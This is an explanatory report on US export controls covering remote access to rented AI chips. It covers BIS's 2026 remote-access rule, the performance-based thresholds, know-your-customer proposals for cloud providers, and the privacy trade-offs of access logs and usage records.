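# Monitoring remote access to AI chips worldwide: feasibility, law and privacy

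## What does it mean to monitor remote access to AI chips?

Monitoring remote access to AI chips means recording and checking who uses these chips over a network from another location. An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models. Engineers loosely call all such chips GPUs because many descend from graphics processors. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones, chiefly to keep them from China. But a company in Shanghai can rent one in Malaysia or Texas and use it over the internet. Officials, researchers and cloud companies disagree about whether anyone can reliably detect such use, and about how much anyone would need to know about every other customer to do so.

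### Clusters and the ways to rent them

To build a large AI model, developers need a cluster of many AI chips, usually in one data centre, joined by fast links so that they can work on a single task. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of chips in the data centres behind advanced models in the tens of thousands. Because that many chips cost so much, many developers rent from a compute provider, a company that sells the use of AI chips whether or not it owns the chips or the building. The usual product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning raw computing capacity on which customers run their own software. Chatbot users also use distant chips, but the chatbot company decides what those chips run.

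How much the provider knows about its customer depends on the kind of deal. In an on-demand cloud, the customer opens an account on a website, enters payment details and rents machines by the hour. The provider runs the account system and sees every machine start and stop. A developer that wants thousands of chips for a year will more often negotiate a lease of a whole cluster. The provider knows which company signed the lease, but after the handover the customer may administer the machines itself and create staff accounts that the provider never sees.

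The company running a data centre may not know who is using the chips inside it. A reseller leases capacity in bulk and rents it out in smaller pieces, so the company knows the reseller, but only the reseller knows its customers, one of which may be another reseller. Some customers own their chips and rent just the building, with its power, cooling and network connection, an arrangement known as colocation. The landlord then knows whose equipment is in the building but has no part in the logins.

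The tenant is the customer that holds the contract or account with the provider. The end user is the organisation for whose benefit the chips are used, and it can be a different company in a different country.

### What happens at a login

In a hypothetical case, a company in Singapore leases 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips in a Malaysian data centre, and an engineer in Shenzhen uses them to train a model.

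An administrator at the Singapore company has created an account for the engineer, under whatever name the administrator chose. To log in, the engineer's computer presents a credential, which is either a password, perhaps with a one-time code, or a cryptographic key, a long secret number stored in a file. The Malaysian machine can check the credential but not who is using it, so anyone with a copy of the key can log in. The connection also comes from a network address (an IP address), which usually gives a fair idea of the country because network operators hold addresses in blocks. But if the engineer connects through a server in the Singapore office, the address will be Singaporean.

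Once logged in, the engineer submits a job, which is a request to run a program on, say, 512 chips for ten days. Scheduling software finds free chips, starts the program and records the account, the number of chips and the times. The engineer can then log off, and for most of the ten days the chips are busy with nobody logged in.

An access log records each login or command, along with the account, time and network address. Keeping such logs is ordinary security practice. In *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins suggested that cloud companies prepare for tighter rules with screening by network address, stricter account management and audit logging. Companies can already buy products for all three.

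### Which chips the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. Exporters need a BIS licence to ship controlled chips to any country in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, and to a number of other countries. Since October 2023 they have also needed a licence for shipments to almost anywhere if they know that a party to the deal is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or has an ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) there. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave the example of an Nvidia H100 bound for a German subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent.

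Officials can approve some exports that require a licence. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they consider applications to ship H200s to China case by case, on conditions that include measures against unauthorised remote use. They still presume refusal when the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China.

BIS decides which chips count mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. The definition in the Federal Register (2025) is

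TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because chip makers count each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. For the H200, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts each step as two operations, so the TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

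Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800, the main threshold for the strictest category. A data-centre chip also falls into that category at 1,600 if it has enough performance per square millimetre of silicon. The H200's score is about 3.3 times the higher threshold and 9.9 times the lower one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put both the H100 and the H200 at almost ten times the threshold, presumably meaning the lower one. The thousand chips in the invented lease have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million.

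### Why renting fell outside the controls

American export rules were designed for goods, software and technology (meaning plans, manuals and know-how) that cross borders. In October 2008 an enquirer asked BIS whether the rules covered selling computing capacity over the internet, explaining that the provider could not see which programs its customers ran. BIS (2009) replied on 13 January 2009 that the rules did not cover this service, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS added that the provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

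BIS attached limits to this. A provider that sends controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to a customer has made an export. An American provider also needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist certain missile projects, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability. That duty has little effect on a provider that cannot see what its customers are running and does not have to ask who they are.

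The same letter dealt with computers that BIS had allowed to be exported on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. BIS decided that the condition did not apply to a cloud in which work moves among many machines and nobody can distinguish access to one machine from access to another. This made sense for the pooled services the enquirer had described, but it fits poorly with a lease under which one customer uses the same thousand chips for a year and the provider knows which chips they are.

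BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that foreign customers use on an American server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, even where the customer was a foreign government, but noted that an export of technology might still occur. So BIS did not conclude in either opinion that cloud computing can never involve an export. Latham & Watkins stress that BIS's cloud opinions answer specific sets of facts and concern the provider's duties, not the customer's.

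These opinions mattered little to AI until October 2022, when BIS began to restrict AI chips but did not change its view of renting. A Chinese company needed a licence to have an H100 shipped to its own data centre in Frankfurt, but not to rent one from another data centre nearby. CSET pointed this out when BIS tightened the chip rules in 2023, and people in Washington began calling it the cloud loophole. BIS narrowed it only with the November 2026 rule, in force since 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as a licence requirement on chips for data centres that supply more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H200s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

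### Where, who, for whom and for what

People who call for "monitoring" may want to know where the chip is, who the tenant is, who the end user is, or what the chip is doing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides verification in much the same way, into end-location, end-user and end-use checks. Its end-user category includes every organisation that acquires or accesses computing power. For rented chips, it helps to separate the tenant from the end user, because they may be different companies, and a provider can know one well without having heard of the other.

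In the hypothetical case, the chips are in Malaysia. The login record identifies the machine, and the provider's inventory shows which building it is in, but this works only if the provider is honest. Someone who has smuggled chips into China will not send logs to BIS, so finding those chips requires inspections or a signal from the chips themselves.

The tenant is the Singapore company. The provider learns this from the contract and can check it against company registers. The login record then links that company's account to particular machines at particular times. Access logs are most useful for this purpose, but only if someone has already established who is behind the account.

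The end user is harder to establish. The Singapore company might be training a model for itself and employ one engineer who lives in Shenzhen, it might be a shell for a Chinese developer, or it might have sublet the cluster to one. Network addresses can't distinguish these cases, because each could produce logins from either China or Singapore. Login records can give a provider reason to ask questions, but the provider would have to look for the answers in ownership records, payments and the tenant's customer list.

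A provider can learn almost nothing from the login about what the chips are doing, and not much more from the job record, which shows only that one program ran on 512 chips for ten days. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell large-scale training from everyday use of a finished model from basic hardware data, and could certainly add up the computing power consumed. They do not think a provider can currently establish what data went into a model, or whether its developer ran a given safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

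### Three reasons to monitor

Egan and Heim (2023) made an early, detailed case for monitoring in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, and credited Microsoft with having already suggested the idea. Know your customer (KYC) is a duty from banking law to establish and verify who a customer is. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to impose this duty on compute providers for customers whose use passed a high threshold, initially set at roughly the computing power used to train models such as GPT-4. Providers would verify the customer and its owners, ask in general terms what the computing power was for, look into subletting, keep records and report high-risk cases. Network addresses in a country of concern would be one of many warning signs.

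They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, arguing that it would push those customers towards other suppliers. They noted that a provider can measure rented access and cut it off at any time, which nobody can do with a chip already delivered. They also argued that controls based on usage can work without sacrificing privacy, because providers already count chip-hours for billing. That is true of the counting, but they also suggest collecting the home addresses, birth dates and government identity numbers of owners and key staff, and they want competing providers to share information about customers who may be evading the scheme.

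Egan and Heim had more than one purpose in mind, and the purposes require different data. One is enforcing chip controls, which is the purpose of the November 2026 rule. BIS (2026) presented that rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Enforcing it depends on knowing where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and how much capacity they get. The place a user logs in from is at best a clue to these facts. For example, a Chinese company's subsidiary can log in from London all year, while an American who logs in from Beijing on a business trip is of no interest for enforcement.

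Detecting dangerous AI training requires knowing how much computation a developer runs and what kind, whatever the developer's nationality. A provider can estimate the total number of operations by multiplying chip-hours by chip speed. A thousand H200s running for thirty days at their theoretical peak would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, though real jobs achieve only part of that. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the most far-reaching version of this monitoring, which would log all access under verified identities and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified, so that governments could pause the training of the most advanced models. A developer could respond by splitting its work among several providers, each of which would see only modest use. Avellar and Grunewald also caution that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development,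 may not need exceptional amounts of computing power, a problem that better records would not solve.

Stopping cyber-attacks from rented servers has the least to do with AI chips. An attacker can do a lot of damage from a cheap, ordinary machine rented for an afternoon, with computing power far below any threshold for frontier AI. An investigator usually starts with the attacking server's network address and needs to find out quickly which account held it at the minute of the attack, who paid, and where the account holder logged in from. The access log is therefore central evidence, and the provider would have to keep it for small customers as well as large ones.

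## What does US law now require providers to find out?

American export law now requires data-centre operators abroad to find out whether Chinese companies own or control the customers using their controlled chips. BIS's summary of this duty does not mention recording logins. The duty comes from BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Unusually, officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that BIS put the 132-page rule into force without first inviting comments, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the details.

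### What triggers the licence requirement

BIS attached the new duty to the chips rather than the rental service. Under section 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer controlled chips if it has "knowledge" that they will be used in a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS applies this to data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes it as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries.

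A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. In export control law, a transfer is a change in who uses an item or what it is used for within a single foreign country, even if the item does not move. Under this definition, BIS can apply its rules to a data centre whose chips arrived years ago. It also does not have to declare that renting out computing power is itself an export, which it denied in 2009 and 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has narrowed its old position considerably but not entirely abandoned it.

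As in BIS's older rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate refusal to investigate. A data centre with large customers would therefore be unwise to rely on BIS's 2009 advice that it need not ask about customers' nationality. But a provider that made sensible enquiries and was deceived by forged company records might well lack the knowledge that triggers the requirement.

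BIS wrote the trigger to cover "direct or indirect access" and computing power supplied "to or for" a company, so the provider has to consider the end user as well as the tenant. Suppose the hypothetical Singapore company that leases 1,000 H200s in Malaysia is an independent business with an engineer who lives in Shenzhen. The engineer's location doesn't trigger section 744.24. The section does apply if the company has a Chinese parent or has sublet the cluster to a Chinese developer. The contract and the login records might look the same in all these cases.

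The rule covers AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Export rules often disregard a small share of American content in a foreign-made product, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed that allowance here, so a controlled American chip remains covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

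BIS defined a significant amount as more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. It takes 758 H100s or 758 H200s to exceed that amount. The number is the same for both because they have the same peak speed, although the H200 has more and faster memory.

Reaching the threshold takes far fewer of the newer chips. In Nvidia's GB200 systems, each Blackwell processor can perform about 5,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 40,000, so 300 of them total 12 million. Nvidia sells these processors in racks of 72. Four racks (288 processors, 11.5 million TPP) fall just below the threshold, and five racks, which can fit in a small data hall, total 14.4 million.

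The threshold measures how fast the chips can work, while laws on large AI models mostly count the total operations used to train a model. To compare the two, it's necessary to assume a period of use and a level of efficiency. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP corresponds to 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Large training runs commonly achieve about 40% of the theoretical peak, and ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the cluster would perform

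7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about four times as many as the cluster could perform in ninety days. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 43 times the cluster's ninety-day total. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double that total, but it would still be below both thresholds.

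The American threshold is less strict than this suggests, because a customer can keep the chips for longer than ninety days. At 40% efficiency, a cluster just under that threshold would pass the European one after about 386 days without needing a licence under section 744.24. Reaching the Californian threshold would take more than ten years. BIS also wants to restrict both training and running advanced models, and a cluster far too small to train a leading model can still be useful for running one.

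A threshold based on the chips' peak speed makes monitoring easier because the provider can use its inventory and the customer's contract to calculate whether the customer reaches it. The provider doesn't need to measure what the chips actually did or look at the customer's work.

### Which customers and sites to add together

When several Chinese companies share a data centre, it is unclear whether their computing power should be added together. Suppose five unrelated companies each rent 200 H200s. Each has about 3.2 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 15.8 million. BIS refers in one place to power supplied to "an entity" and elsewhere to power supplied to "companies". Morrison Foerster describe the threshold in terms of what the data centre provides to such companies, and list the method of aggregation as a key issue for public comment.

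How much data a provider would have to collect depends on the answer. If BIS counts each customer separately, the provider could concentrate on customers with hundreds of chips. If BIS adds customers together, the provider would also have to find out who owns much smaller customers, because any of them could contribute to the total.

BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites connected closely enough to pool their machines, share jobs and keep copies of the same data, as if they were one facility. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between neighboring buildings. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the capacity that serves customers from D:5 countries and Macau separate from the rest.

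Capacity at sites that aren't linked appears to count separately. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of three unrelated providers, which is 11.1 million TPP per provider and about 33 million in total. It would struggle to train one large model across all three sites, since that needs fast connections between the chips. It could still use all three sites to run separate experiments or serve a finished model to customers.

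### What a provider must find out, and whether that includes logins

BIS requires "robust due diligence" from data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters. They have to find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. This covers more kinds of ownership than the licence requirement does. For example, a company based in London with a Chinese investor holding 15% of its shares doesn't have a Chinese ultimate parent, so the investment alone would not make a licence necessary. The provider is still supposed to discover the investment, partly because a minority investor can sometimes control a company through voting rights or a contract.

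Access logs contain no information about ownership. BIS frames the duty around knowledge of the customer, and its summary includes no instruction to record each login, keep network addresses or report users' names. The rule does amend Part 762, the recordkeeping section of the regulations, which already requires companies to keep documents about export transactions, generally for five years. These are typically contracts, invoices and correspondence rather than records of who used a machine and when.

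Access logs may still matter as evidence of what a provider knew. Suppose the Singapore company has told its provider that it has no connection with China, and the provider's security team then sees forty accounts logging in from Hangzhou every working day. This does not prove that a Chinese company is the end user, but if the provider ignores it, an investigator could use the logs to argue that the provider was aware of a high probability that one was. A provider that already keeps access logs therefore has a reason to look at them. A cautious lawyer might recommend collecting more, and BIS could attach recordkeeping conditions to an individual licence.

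Providers need to keep checking customers after they sign the contract, although BIS's summary doesn't say how often. A Chinese company could, for example, buy a customer months after the provider checked it. If a data centre later begins to supply more than 12 million TPP to companies covered by the rule, the owner, operator or anyone else who makes the transfer must get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original purchase of the chips.

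BIS reviews licence applications case by case. It hasn't announced a general presumption of refusal for these data centres, so some Chinese customers may be able to keep renting at this scale with permission. But a provider can apply only if it knows it needs a licence.

### Recommendation systems and existing services

The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop's customers or videos for a social media feed. BIS considers that they don't pose the same threat to national security.

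The BIS rule depends mainly on ownership, but to use this exemption, a provider needs to know what the chips are being used for. A social media company can run a recommendation system on a cluster in the morning and train a language model on it in the afternoon, with the same chips and staff accounts. The provider can ask the customer for a written promise, but verifying it would require evidence about the workload.

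BIS gave data centres already providing these services ninety days from the effective date to get a licence, so the deadline is 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests that BIS's greatest power over a foreign operator is its ability to cut off the supply of new chips, since it may have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American office. Morrison Foerster raise questions about the deadline's scope and how it fits with the exemption for recommendation systems. A separate thirty-day provision protects certain shipments already on their way.

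BIS has also warned governments that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Foreign companies involved in evasion could end up on the Entity List, a US list of organisations that exporters generally cannot supply without a licence.

### A separate rule for five countries

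The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries higher than normal. The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if no Chinese company will ever use the chips remotely.

BIS made an exception for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, so an American cloud company can stock a data centre in Malaysia with chips without this licence. According to Stan, the exception depends on monthly reports, and Morrison Foerster specify that the company exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips must file them. The exception does not remove the restriction in section 744.24, so the company must still know whether it is renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

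If the Malaysian operator in the hypothetical case wants to buy another 1,000 H200s, the seller needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. If a Chinese company is behind the Singapore tenant, the operator also needs to deal with section 744.24, including for the chips it already has.

### What the law required before November

Lawyers disagree with BIS about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions "significant but contestable". Wiley Rein believe that US export controls previously did not bar data centres from providing remote access to places where exporting the chips would have required a licence.

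The disagreement stems from the licence requirement that took effect on 17 November 2023, which depends on where a company is headquartered rather than where the chip is sent. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS describes this requirement as covering exports of chips "for entities headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau. On a broad reading, "for" could include a Chinese tenant for whom a Malaysian company bought and installed a cluster, while a narrow reading would include only the company that received the chips. The Malaysian company could cite BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 to argue that it had no reason to expect the broad reading.

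BIS added to the uncertainty while trying to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* describes the rule's plan to sort countries into three tiers. The aim was to spread AI to countries that posed no concern while keeping advanced American and allied technology from strategic competitors. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule included the first American export controls on certain model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

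In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would rescind it. It also warned exporters that year that they might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud company if they knew the company would train models for Chinese customers for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covered some remote access for those uses but did not restrict Chinese customers generally.

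BIS first placed the 2023 headquarters requirement in section 744.23, and the Diffusion Rule later moved it to section 742.6. Companies could therefore reasonably wonder whether BIS's promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had also suspended the older requirement. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied, including to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026).

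BIS was more lenient with data centres that might already have received chips without the necessary licence. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, the May guidance did not require them to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of those chips until further notice. But less than six months later, BIS gave some of the same operators ninety days to get a licence for the service they were providing with the chips.

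On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the policy therefore could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress and the head of the GAO. The firm thought the finding had limited practical effect, since the GAO can't force BIS to enforce anything, but that it added to the confusion. The November rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which ended the dispute over whether BIS had to enforce it.

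### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

In January 2026 BIS had already asked exporters to identify certain remote users in a different situation, the sale of chips to China and Macau. Its revised policy on those sales allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the processors in the GB200 have almost twice the permitted TPP.

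An exporter that wants to benefit from the policy has to make several certifications, including one that identifies its customers' remote end users in specified countries of concern (Mayer Brown, 2026). So if a Chinese data centre buys H200s and plans to rent them to a company in one of those countries, the exporter has to find out about that company and tell BIS.

Under the text in the Federal Register, the final recipient of the chips must also use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, the exporter's certification about prohibited users and uses covers people who will receive remote access as well as the direct recipients of the chips. BIS also caps the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau at half of the total sent to customers for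 use in the United States.

These conditions come closer to identifying the end user than anything in BIS's summary of the November rule, but they apply only to particular chips sold into China under licence, not to the much larger group of data centres elsewhere. The exporter also depends heavily on its buyer for the names. A list submitted with an application covers the customers the buyer has or expects at that point, so BIS can't use it to find out who will log in a year later or whether a listed customer has shared its account.

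### Data centres on American soil

The November rule leaves out data centres in the United States. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, pointed this out in early December, writing in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule omits these data centres because of the legal mechanism BIS chose. Delivering a chip from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Texas isn't an export. Giving the chip a new user there isn't a transfer either, because under the regulations a transfer takes place within a foreign country.

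A data centre in Malaysia that rents 758 H200s to a Chinese company needs a licence, while one in Texas can rent the same company 10,000 without a licence under section 744.24. American officials can inspect the Texas data centre or demand its records far more easily, so the company's use of the chips may be less hidden there. But the Texas provider has no corresponding duty under the November rule to find out who the customer's ultimate parent is. BIS's January 2024 proposal to make American IaaS providers identify their foreign customers would have addressed part of this gap.

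Congress could close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. The bill would add remote access, so BIS could require a licence for using a controlled item over a network even if the item stayed where it was. BIS could then regulate remote access directly, without relying on a chip's shipment or a change in its use abroad, and could write rules for data centres in Texas as well as Malaysia.

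The dispute over the bill's scope is mainly about what counts as a cloud computing service. A widely used definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, includes raw computing capacity, platforms for building programs, and finished software that customers use through a browser. A law that covered all three could apply to a Chinese company using an American chatbot or accounting program, as well as one renting a cluster. Like chips, software and technology are "items" under the Export Control Reform Act, so the authority could extend beyond AI hardware.

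A narrow definition also has a drawback. If Congress covered only raw computing capacity, a provider might offer a managed service in which the customer supplies the data and model design and the provider's staff start the training. The customer would get much the same benefit from the chips without administering the machines. BIS could address some of these cases by choosing which uses need a licence, but providers wouldn't know which customers they must check until it issued its regulations.

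The Senate has not passed the bill. Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending on 4 December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first. If it becomes law, BIS will have the authority to regulate remote access directly, but providers will not have to collect any new records until BIS issues a rule requiring them to. For now, the audit logging that Latham & Watkins recommended to cloud companies is preparation for a possible requirement.

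## Which records would show who is using a chip?

No single record shows which organisation is using a particular chip. The evidence comes from four kinds of records, often held by different companies: identity and ownership, allocation, access, and workload telemetry. The fullest official attempt to specify such records is BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal that would have applied to American cloud companies but never took effect.

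### What each layer contains and who holds it

Identity and ownership records show who the customer is, and are held by the provider or reseller that signed the contract. They include incorporation papers, the names of directors and shareholders, the contract and payment details, and may trace ownership up to the ultimate parent. When the Commerce Department asked in 2021 what American providers collect before opening an account, respondents said that there was no uniform set but that providers normally want an email address and a payment method. A company negotiating a lease worth millions of dollars must usually provide much more, if only to show that it can pay. These records can contain home addresses and card numbers, and ITIF, a technology think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that creating and sharing customer information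 brings new privacy risks. The records may also be false or out of date.

Allocation records show which chips a customer has, how many, and for how long. An on-demand cloud provider creates them automatically because it bills by the hour. For a long lease, the provider may have little more than the contract and a list of serial numbers. The tenant's own scheduling software then records which of its staff or customers used which chips, so if the tenant is a reseller, the provider can't see how the capacity was divided. Allocation records contain little personal information, but they are commercially sensitive because they could reveal to a competitor that a company has just rented enough chips to train a much larger model.

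Access logs cover two kinds of login. Customers log in to the provider's website to start machines, add staff and pay bills, and the provider records this. Engineers also log in to the rented machines themselves, and if the customer administers those machines, it may be the only company with a record of those logins. Of all the records, access logs reveal the most about individuals. A few months of login times and network addresses can show when an engineer starts work, takes holidays and travels abroad. However, the logs identify only an account, which several people may share.

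Workload telemetry measures machines at work, including their power consumption, network traffic and chip utilisation (how busy each chip is). A landlord that provides only the building can usually measure a customer's power use and the volume of data passing through its connection. Whoever administers the servers gets the readings from the chips. These measurements don't include names, so they can show who is using a chip only if someone combines them with other records. Companies still treat telemetry as confidential because it may give clues about the kind of work they are doing.

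### Where the 2024 proposal came from

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud infrastructure (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers for theft and espionage, then moved to new ones before investigators could get any records. Some of them rented through foreign resellers that might not know who their customers were.

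The department asked for advice in September 2021 and received 21 comments. It had not yet proposed any rules when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, a much broader order on AI, in October 2023. The order added requirements that foreign resellers verify their customers too, and that providers report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. On 29 January 2024, BIS published a single proposal covering both the original and the added requirements.

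BIS's proposal would have covered any American company offering IaaS, including resellers and companies giving free trials, but not the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. A Malaysian company renting out its own chips in Malaysia would therefore have had no duties, and neither would an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary. The November 2026 rule has almost the opposite coverage.

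### What providers would have had to collect

Each provider would have written a Customer Identification Program, a document setting out how it collects, checks and stores information about customers. BIS wanted providers to obtain at least the following from foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners:

- a full legal name or, for a company, every name it has done business under
- an address and the places from which the customer will use the service
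- for a company, the jurisdiction where it is registered and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the network addresses used for access or administration, with the date and time of each access.

A beneficial owner was any individual who owned or controlled at least 25% of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. Egan and Heim had wanted providers to collect national identity numbers, but BIS left these out because it considered them burdensome to verify and unnecessary.

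BIS oddly put the item on network addresses in a list of things to obtain before opening an account, when there are no logins to record. But it also linked the item to "ongoing verification" of who controls the account, so it presumably wanted a running log. It is less clear which logins the log would include. BIS defined an account as the formal business relationship between provider and customer, and its explanation referred to access to "the Account". On a narrow reading, the provider would have had to record logins to its own website but not an engineer's direct login to a rented machine. In the hypothetical Malaysian case, the direct login is the one that would show a connection from Shenzhen.

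Providers could verify customers with documents, other methods, or both. They had to be able to form "a reasonable belief" that they knew each customer's true identity. For cases where they couldn't, their written programs had to state when they would refuse to open an account, whether the customer could use a restricted or closely monitored account in the meantime, and when they would close the account. The programs also had to deal with legitimate customers who failed the checks.

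American customers were exempt, but providers can't know who is American without asking. So BIS expected providers to collect the basic information from everyone who applied for an account, and to verify the identities of only the foreign applicants. It asked for comments on whether providers should have to securely delete the information after establishing that only Americans owned and could use an account.

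### Retention, resellers and certification

Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. That is shorter than the five years that generally apply to export records, but the two years would start only when the customer left, so a provider could end up with eight-year-old login addresses for a customer who stayed six years. BIS also wanted providers to protect the records with encryption or similar measures and to limit access to employees who needed them.

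The provider would have kept the records and made them available to investigators with a lawful request. Each year, it would have sent BIS a certification describing its verification methods and its tools for detecting malicious activity. The certification would also have given the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers, and details of foreign accounts the provider had been unable to verify. BIS would therefore have learned a lot about how well the system worked without routinely receiving customers' names.

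American providers could have worked only with foreign resellers that had an equivalent program. They would have had ten days to give BIS a copy of a reseller's program on request, and thirty days to end the relationship if they knew the reseller had not fixed its failings. But the reseller would still have held its customers' files, in its own country.

The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from BIS's identification rules if it had a good enough program for detecting and preventing abuse. Officials would consider, among other things, whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with law enforcement and took part in an industry group for sharing data in ways that protect privacy. Exempt providers would still have to report AI training.

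### Reports on large training runs

A provider would have had fifteen days to tell BIS about a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyber-attacks. Foreign resellers would have reported through their American supplier. The duty depended on the provider's "knowledge", as BIS's export rules define it.

BIS wanted the report to repeat the customer's identity and payment details, including the log of network addresses and access times. It also wanted the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of chips, how the customer protected the finished model's weights, and any serious security breaches in the previous four years. A provider could work out the first few of these from its own allocation records but would have had to ask the customer about security.

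BIS didn't say how large a model had to be. It planned to issue the technical conditions separately and update them as AI developed. It also asked providers to describe the tools they used to detect such training, without saying what data the tools should use.

The proposal covered identity and ownership in detail, was somewhat ambiguous about access, and barely covered the other two layers. BIS didn't require any record of which chips ordinary customers had rented or for how long, perhaps because billing already produces one. It also didn't require anyone to keep data on power, network traffic or chip utilisation.

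### What became of the proposal

BIS has not finalised the proposed rule. In January 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports and the extra duties for resellers. He left his own Executive Order 13984 in place, so BIS could still finalise the core rules on identifying foreign customers.

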